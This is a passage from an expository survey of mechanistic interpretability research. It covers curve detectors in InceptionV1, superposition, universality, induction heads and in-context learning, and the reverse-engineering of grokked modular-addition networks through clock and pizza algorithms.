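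The hand-written circuit is a stronger test. Olah's talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The researcher set around 50,000 weights without copying from the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the circuit's responses to drawn curves with those of the real neurons and found that they approximately matched across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written circuit was less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture, so it captured the main algorithm but not everything the network had learned about curves.

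A wrong reading of the weights would probably have produced a circuit that did not work. But a competent engineer could write a curve detector without having seen InceptionV1, so the replacement is evidence about InceptionV1 only because it resembles the original, both in its responses and in how it builds curves from lines. Few later claims in the field have had as much support. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them, although they said the basics had been clear at first glance.

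### Beyond curves

Anyone might have guessed that a vision system would have curve detectors, but nobody had predicted the fifteen neurons reported in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, and they seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Finding them gives some reassurance that the researchers were not just seeing what they expected.

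Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for detecting dog heads across four of the later layers. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. These pathways inhibit each other, then combine into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier, and the researchers were rather surprised that the network had learned something better.

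Olah and colleagues wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, meaning that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In one example Olah gave, the team removed the detector for heads and necks facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right.

### A compiled program without source code

Olah often explains the goal by comparison with ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor that people can hardly read. Reverse engineers start from the binary and try to recover what the program does. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, lists these correspondences:

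| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the comparison to argue that interpretability is possible. There are far too many possible images for anyone to understand a network by going through them all. A large program also has too many possible inputs to check, but reverse engineers can understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. But a line of code such as y = x + 5 is useless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, so Olah considers finding the network's variables the central task.

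Olah suggested in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel. He said the biggest difference from software is that a network never had any source code. Someone reverse-engineering a binary can usually assume that a programmer once thought about it in terms of meaningful variables. Training turns an objective directly into weights, so researchers may have to invent a readable version.

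The comparison is also imperfect for memory. Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Olah argues that networks similarly tend to give a feature its own neuron, because each neuron applies its simple function separately. This fits the result of Bau and colleagues' rotation test. But many neurons, unlike most bytes, respond to several unrelated things.

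AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the word "mechanistic" brings to mind simple clockwork, and that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt that mechanistic interpretability will work in practice. The curve circuit shows that it can work on a small part of a network, but does not answer the objection about whole networks. Olah conceded in 2020 that nobody understood any non-trivial network.

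### What the researchers could not explain

By then, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80 percent of those in the first five layers. Most of the rest were in later layers.

The most serious obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property, but feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Such neurons make weights hard to read. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot consider separately.

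In one circuit, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars and little else, using windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues guessed that the network mixes features this way to represent more of them than it has neurons, and called the idea superposition.

The ten curve detectors turned out to be an incomplete set, with gaps between some of their orientations. A few other neurons responded to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and found curve features at several of the missing orientations. One double-curve neuron split into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. This third feature shrank as Gorton made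 the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, which suggests that the method partly created it.

Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. This check is useful because sparse autoencoders can find describable features even in random networks. However, Gorton presents selected examples and does not try to show how common such cases are. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists understanding the network on a larger scale as future work.

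### Do other networks learn the same things?

If every network had its own features and circuits, months of work on ten neurons would reveal little about anything else. Olah and colleagues compared this to studying cells in a world where every species had completely different cells. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest form, but if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

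Their evidence in 2020 was that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. A few low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. In his 2023 talk, Olah still said every vision model his team had looked at contained curve detectors.

InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, and nobody is sure why. Cammarata and colleagues saw the same quirk in curve detectors from many models, including ones trained on images of places. Many networks would be expected to detect curves, because curves are useful to any vision system. The quirk has no obvious use, so finding it in many models is better evidence that they build their curve detectors in similar ways.

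The universality of circuits is still only a suggestion, because all of this evidence concerns features. To establish it, researchers would have to find matching features across several layers of several networks and show that the same pattern of weights connects them, according to Olah and colleagues, who had not done this. They also warned against relying on earlier findings that neurons in different networks have correlated activations, because detectors for different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would also be highly correlated. The same caution applies to the newer evidence of similar representations that Simon and colleagues reviewed.

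Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to curves in animal brains long before the Circuits thread, and researchers still study how they work. *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026), for example, models such cells in the primary visual cortex with filters similar to the edge detectors in image networks. People noticed the resemblance between these cells and InceptionV1's curve detectors after the fact. Olah and colleagues thought a successful prediction would be much stronger evidence, and some neuroscientists suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a good feature to look for in brains.

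There is also evidence against universality. Olah reported that some networks trained to play Atari video games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Photographs are far more varied than the screens of a simple game, so universality may depend on how varied the training data is.

Meta AI (2020) tested whether networks need readable neurons by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged neurons from responding to particular classes of image. This had little effect on performance and sometimes improved it. Networks can apparently perform well without these class-specific neurons, which may be common more because of how networks are usually trained than because networks need them. The result is less damaging to the claim about features, since a feature can be a combination of neurons, and a curve detector is not tied to one class of image.

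The evidence for universality is thus good for a few simple features of networks trained on photographs, but weak for whole circuits and for other kinds of networks. Universality was especially doubtful for language models. Olah pointed out that transformers seem to have much more superposition than vision models, and that their attention heads are a new kind of component. When the researchers turned to language in 2021, they could reuse their methods but had to look for circuits from scratch.

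## Induction heads: a mechanism found in two-layer transformers and sought in large ones

The Circuits thread had analyzed a network built for practical use, but Olah's team, by then at Anthropic, found the neurons in transformers much harder to label than curve detectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore trained transformers so simple that they could multiply out the weights and read the result, and planned to work up to more complex ones.

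### Transformers without neurons

The biggest simplification was to leave out the MLP layers and keep only the attention heads. Apart from choosing which positions to read from, such a model only multiplies and adds, so a researcher can combine all the weight matrices on a path from an input token to an output prediction into a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues also left out the MLP layers because they had made little progress on them, which they called a major weakness of their work.

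"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compared models with zero, one and two layers of attention. A model with no layers converts the current token into a vector, then converts that vector directly into logits, the scores that become probabilities for the next token. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

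A one-layer model can also use earlier tokens, but each head combines only one of them at a time with the current token. For instance, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams. In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads, which allows something closer to an algorithm than a lookup table.

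### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head attends to some earlier positions more than others. Where it attends and what it moves from there depend on different weights, which one can multiply out into two separate matrices:

QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E

W_E converts tokens into vectors, W_U converts the final vector into logits, and the matrices between them belong to the head. Both products have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. QK (for "query" and "key") gives an attention score for every pair of current token and earlier token. OV (for "output" and "value") gives the amount by which attending to each earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The logits of a one-layer model at position i are then

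logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · OV_h t_j

where t_j stands for the token at position j and A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that head h gives to position j. The first term holds the simple pairs and the second the skip-trigrams.

Every number in these matrices has a known meaning because it connects one token to another. The matrices also explain some odd mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because QK does not include the next token and OV does not include the current one. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

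Most of the heads copied, meaning they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues detected copying automatically by using the eigenvalues of the OV matrix. An eigenvector here is a combination of tokens that the matrix turns into a multiple of itself. If that multiple, the eigenvalue, is positive, those tokens raise their own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model had clearly more positive ones.

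Elhage and colleagues were cautious about claiming to fully understand this model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. They understand the algorithm, but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

### How the model gets from A to B

In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated sequences and named them induction heads. Suppose token A is at position 5, B follows at position 6, and A appears again at position 20. The model then has to predict the token at position 21.

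In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and adds information about A to the residual stream at position 6. The residual stream there now encodes both the current token, B, and the token before it, A.

In the second layer, the induction head at position 20 compares the current token, A, with what the previous-token head has written at each earlier position. Its attention score for position j is roughly

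score(20, j) = x₂₀ᵀ W x_(j−1)

where x is a token's vector and W gives a high value when two tokens match. The index j − 1 is the important part. Position 6 gets a high score because the token before it was A. Without this shift, the head would have matched position 5 and copied A instead of B.

The head turns scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If position 6 scores 5 and the other 19 positions score 0, position 6 gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or about 89 percent. The head's OV matrix then copies the token at position 6, which raises the logit of B.

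A one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, and the token B contains no information about the A before it. The two heads therefore have to work together across layers. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, since the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. The output could also go into the queries (Q-composition) or the values (V-composition), but V-composition mattered little in this model.

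If this account is right, induction heads should work on text that makes no sense. Elhage and colleagues tested them on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. The weights also supported the account, since the matching matrix and the copying matrix of every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues. However, a software bug had hidden some of the connections. Olah later reported that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

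In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how complete the account was in similar two-layer models. Scherlis replaced each head's learned attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head the rule recovered. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, a simple rule for matching A recovered about 65 percent, and matching pairs of tokens as well added 10 percentage points. The simple account therefore explains most of what an induction head does, but about a quarter remained unexplained even after pair matching was added.

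### The case for larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions, without changes to its weights. They measured it as how much lower the model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, averaged over many texts. They studied 34 models, including a series of ordinary transformers with 13 million to 13 billion weights.

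They could not multiply out the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Different circuits can meet this definition. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a second method, in which an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

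Much of their evidence comes from timing. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context score rose abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. It went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump there. Afterward, a model was better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the text had been followed by "Dursley".

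Something else could have caused both changes. Perhaps this is when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots from the whole of training.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each key mixed the current token with the one before it:

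k_j′ = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The change performs the previous-token head's function, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with the change showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models with the change showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement in small models, but larger models may have other mechanisms.

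The strongest evidence came from ablation, which here means removing induction heads from a model. In small attention-only models, ablations showed that these heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score. The heads also clearly mattered in small models with MLPs, but removing a head there can disturb neurons that depend on it, which makes the effect harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken a lot of compute.

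"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples from a 13-billion-weight model. One head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Such heads seem to match meanings rather than exact tokens, which would make induction much more useful, but a few chosen heads cannot show how much in-context learning works this way.

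The two remaining arguments are weaker. One is that a head that finds and copies earlier continuations must help with some predictions, which is surely true but leaves its share open. The other is that the curves look alike at every size, so the mechanism is probably the same. Olsson and colleagues themselves warned against extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude. They graded their evidence as follows, taking the strongest argument for each case:

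| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues were also puzzled that the score was about the same for all models after the change, even for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights. The large models predicted every token better, but they gained their advantage early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens. Because the score barely differs between these models, it is unlikely to capture everything people mean by in-context learning.

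### Do large models have them?

There is good evidence that induction heads exist in large models, though whether they explain most in-context learning there is a separate question. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a head with a matching score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights had 13 to 15 induction heads, but similar models with a built-in copying component had only 4. Networks therefore seem to learn these heads because they need some way to copy.

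It is not obvious which heads in two networks count as the same, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Head 3 in layer 5 of one model need not correspond to head 3 in layer 5 of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five dimensions along which a finding might generalise and tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, the kind induction circuits need for their first step. Trott used nine random seeds (separate training runs from different starting weights) at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

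| Dimension | What it asks of two models | Previous-token heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the parts do the same job? | Similar attention, but no test of its effect on predictions |
| Developmental | Do they appear at the same point in training? | Yes, around step 1,000 |
| Positional | Are they in similar layers? | Only loosely |
| Relational | Do they interact with other parts in the same way? | No test |
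| Configurational | Do they occupy similar regions of weight space? | No test |

Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2 billion tokens, shortly before the window that Olsson and colleagues found in their full-scale models. The curves of previous-token attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token. But even among the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

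Trott considers induction heads promising candidates for generalisation because earlier work supports four of the five dimensions, all except the configurational one. They are also clearly useful for predicting text, and their definition refers to tokens rather than to a human concept that a network may not share. This evidence for universality is much stronger than what the vision researchers had for whole circuits, although GPT-2's second method suggests that the resemblance does not always extend to the details. Trott's own experiment covers only a narrow range of models, all with the same design and training data.

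### Do they explain in-context learning?

Researchers more often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a good model answers "Lima". Literal induction cannot produce this answer, because neither "Peru" nor "Lima" has appeared earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss-based meaning because it was more general.

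*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a mechanism that better fits the few-shot meaning. Certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital", called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In the language model GPT-J, some, but not all, of the heads with the largest effect were also induction heads.

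Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they used activation patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for that task. The head's score is

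S = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

In seven of the twelve models, the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2 percent by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

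Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks using ten-example prompts. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, although removing induction heads was still worse than removing random ones. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as much as it did with random removal. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

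The loss-based score gave the opposite result. In the larger models, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank with model size. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues. The disagreement is also partly about how to count heads that do both jobs. Leaving those heads in place isolates the effect of pure induction, but it may also spare the more abstract heads that Olsson and colleagues hoped would explain large models. The ablations do show that literal copying is not the main source of few-shot accuracy in the larger models.

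Induction might still be a necessary stage in learning. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculated that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, but they did not test this by intervening in training.

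Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did intervene by training a model with a billion weights and ignoring its loss on every token that it could have predicted by finding an earlier copy of the same pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7 percent of the training data. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

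Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. The ordinary model averaged 20.6 percent accuracy and the altered one 19.5 percent. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 percent and the altered one scored 22.1 percent. Function-vector heads still formed, and the abilities emerged at similar times in both models. This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden formation of strong induction heads. Weak induction heads may still have helped, and more capable models could behave differently, since both of these got most answers wrong.

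The same experiment suggests a different explanation for the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues found: their score mostly measured the model learning to copy. Tokens that can be predicted by copying are common enough in natural text to dominate the average. Among tokens that the ordinary model could not predict this way, its loss-based score showed no sudden jump.

Induction heads remain important when a task is close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance and severely impaired that of a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

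The importance of induction heads also depends on how engineers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-weight model with one that grew during training by duplicating its layers and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads still mattered. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that had already shown induction early in training, before duplication spread them through the network.

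## Modular addition: a fully decoded toy network and arithmetic in real language models

Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the weights of their small transformers only because they had left out the MLP layers. Researchers have also decoded a transformer that has an MLP layer and does only addition modulo 113. They understand its algorithm well enough to replace most of its neurons with formulas. Several teams have looked for the same algorithm in language models, which can add ordinary numbers.

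### Memorising first, generalising later

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Adding modulo a number p means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

There are only p × p such sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on several artificial tasks of this kind. Some networks got every training example right but did no better than chance on the rest, so they had evidently memorised the examples. Much later in training, they got all the rest right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking, and found that it took longer in networks with less training data.

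The delay is puzzling because there seems to be no reason for a network to change once it gets its training examples right. An engineer watching the test score would probably have stopped training long before the jump.

### The clock in the weights

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction-head research at Anthropic, reverse-engineered a grokked network with Chan and colleagues in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorised these sums early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

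The algorithm they recovered places numbers on a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It uses a constant w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network computes the answer in four steps.

1. The table that converts tokens into vectors turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them, using two identities from school trigonometry:

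   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the scores, giving the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

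The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. For c = 2 the score is (−0.22)² + 0.97², which is 1 apart from rounding. For c = 1, whose cosine and sine are 0.62 and 0.78, it is (−0.22)(0.62) + (0.97)(0.78) ≈ 0.62. The full set of scores is:

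| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113, the points are much closer together. At any single frequency the network uses, some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, while the right one scores 1. Using several frequencies solves this problem because each has different near misses. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, that answer's total score is only about 1.4, while the right one's is 5.

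### How well the evidence supports it

Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, had noticed that activations in a network of this kind rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Nanda and colleagues therefore applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Random vectors would have spread over all 56 possible frequencies, but the table of token vectors had noticeable strength at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

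Nanda and colleagues could also rebuild the matrix of weights from the neurons to the logits from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with an error of less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the predicted function, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in the MLP layer's output. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, an expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

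They also replaced or removed parts of the network to see whether it really depended on what they had found:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP output | 5.27 |

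Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss slightly. The original loss was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical importance, but it means the removed parts were not helping.

This evidence is more complete than that for curve circuits or induction heads because it covers every stage from input to output. Results were broadly similar for networks with other random initializations, depths and primes. But 79 neurons fit their formulas less well, and Nanda and colleagues did not isolate exactly how the layers multiply sines by cosines. An MLP layer of this type cannot directly multiply two activations, so it can only approximate the products.

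### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track how it formed. Throughout training they computed two modified losses, which they called progress measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the logits that the trained network ends up using, to see how well the clock worked by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples. Removing them should barely affect a memorised list, which should be spread over many frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on the clock.

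During the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected from memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the clock formed. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network was losing what it had memorised.

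Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The clock can match the memorised list on the training data with smaller weights, so training gradually favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with plenty of training data they generalised without a delay.

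The two progress measures can be calculated only after training, because a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when a jump would happen, and that their measures applied only to small networks on this one task. Still, their work convincingly shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause inside the network.

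Grokking is not limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. Training loss plotted against that size is shaped like an L, and test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data perfectly but generalise only once its weights have shrunk to the bottom of the U. Because they had to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, their result does not mean that ordinary training on these data usually involves a long delay.

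### Pizzas and cosets

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying sines by cosines in the way the clock requires. It can start by averaging the two points, which an attention head does simply by attending equally to both numbers. The average has the coordinates

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

This point lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on the sum. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2, and both pairs have their midpoint at 231 degrees. The pair 2 and 0 has the same sum, but its midpoint is at 51 degrees, on the opposite half of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 103 degrees, the position of 2. The lines for the different answers divide the circle like cuts through a pizza.

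However, the midpoint can land close to the centre, which weakens the signal. For 5 and 4 it is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, but for 6 and 3 it is only 0.22. Using several frequencies helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually are not at another.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks similar to Nanda's tended to learn this method. Networks switched sharply between the clock and the pizza as the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength. Many ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and some learned more complex solutions. Even for a task this small, a correct account of one network may be wrong for a similar one.

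A similar disagreement arose over a larger family of tasks. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The rule must also be associative, meaning that how three elements are bracketed doesn't affect the result. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and the ways of shuffling five cards form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on various groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. It assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices can be rotations, as in the clock algorithm.

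Chughtai and colleagues supported this with evidence from the networks' weights and logits and from ablations. They could describe the whole family of circuits the networks drew on, but which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called their evidence for universality mixed.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rival explanation based on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and its cosets divide the larger group into equal-sized sets. For example, the shuffles that leave the top card in place form a subgroup, and those that bring the second card to the top form one of its cosets. Knowing which coset contains an answer narrows down the possibilities, and combining cosets of several subgroups can identify the answer exactly. The two teams had both studied networks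 trained on the same kind of task, but they inferred different algorithms.

Cosets may also help reconcile the clock with the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compared neurons from a network of each kind. Neurons in one cluster of the pizza network had a frequency of 15 with p = 59, so their activations peaked about every 59/15, or 3.9, numbers. A neuron that responded strongly to a also did so to a + 4 and a − 4. Each cluster favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and clusters with different spacings together identify the right one. The paper describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be determined from its remainders after division by several suitable divisors. It found the same pattern in the clock network.

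Both networks run the same algorithm at this level of description, but not at the level of individual multiplications. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it, but they do not try it on arithmetic. The ambiguity matters in practice for language models, because finding that a model represents numbers on a circle is not enough to tell whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

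### Waves in GPT-2

Ordinary addition does not obviously require circles, because the full sum does not wrap around, but the last digit does because it is the sum modulo 10. A language model could therefore use a circle to work out the last digit and some other method to work out the rough size of the answer.

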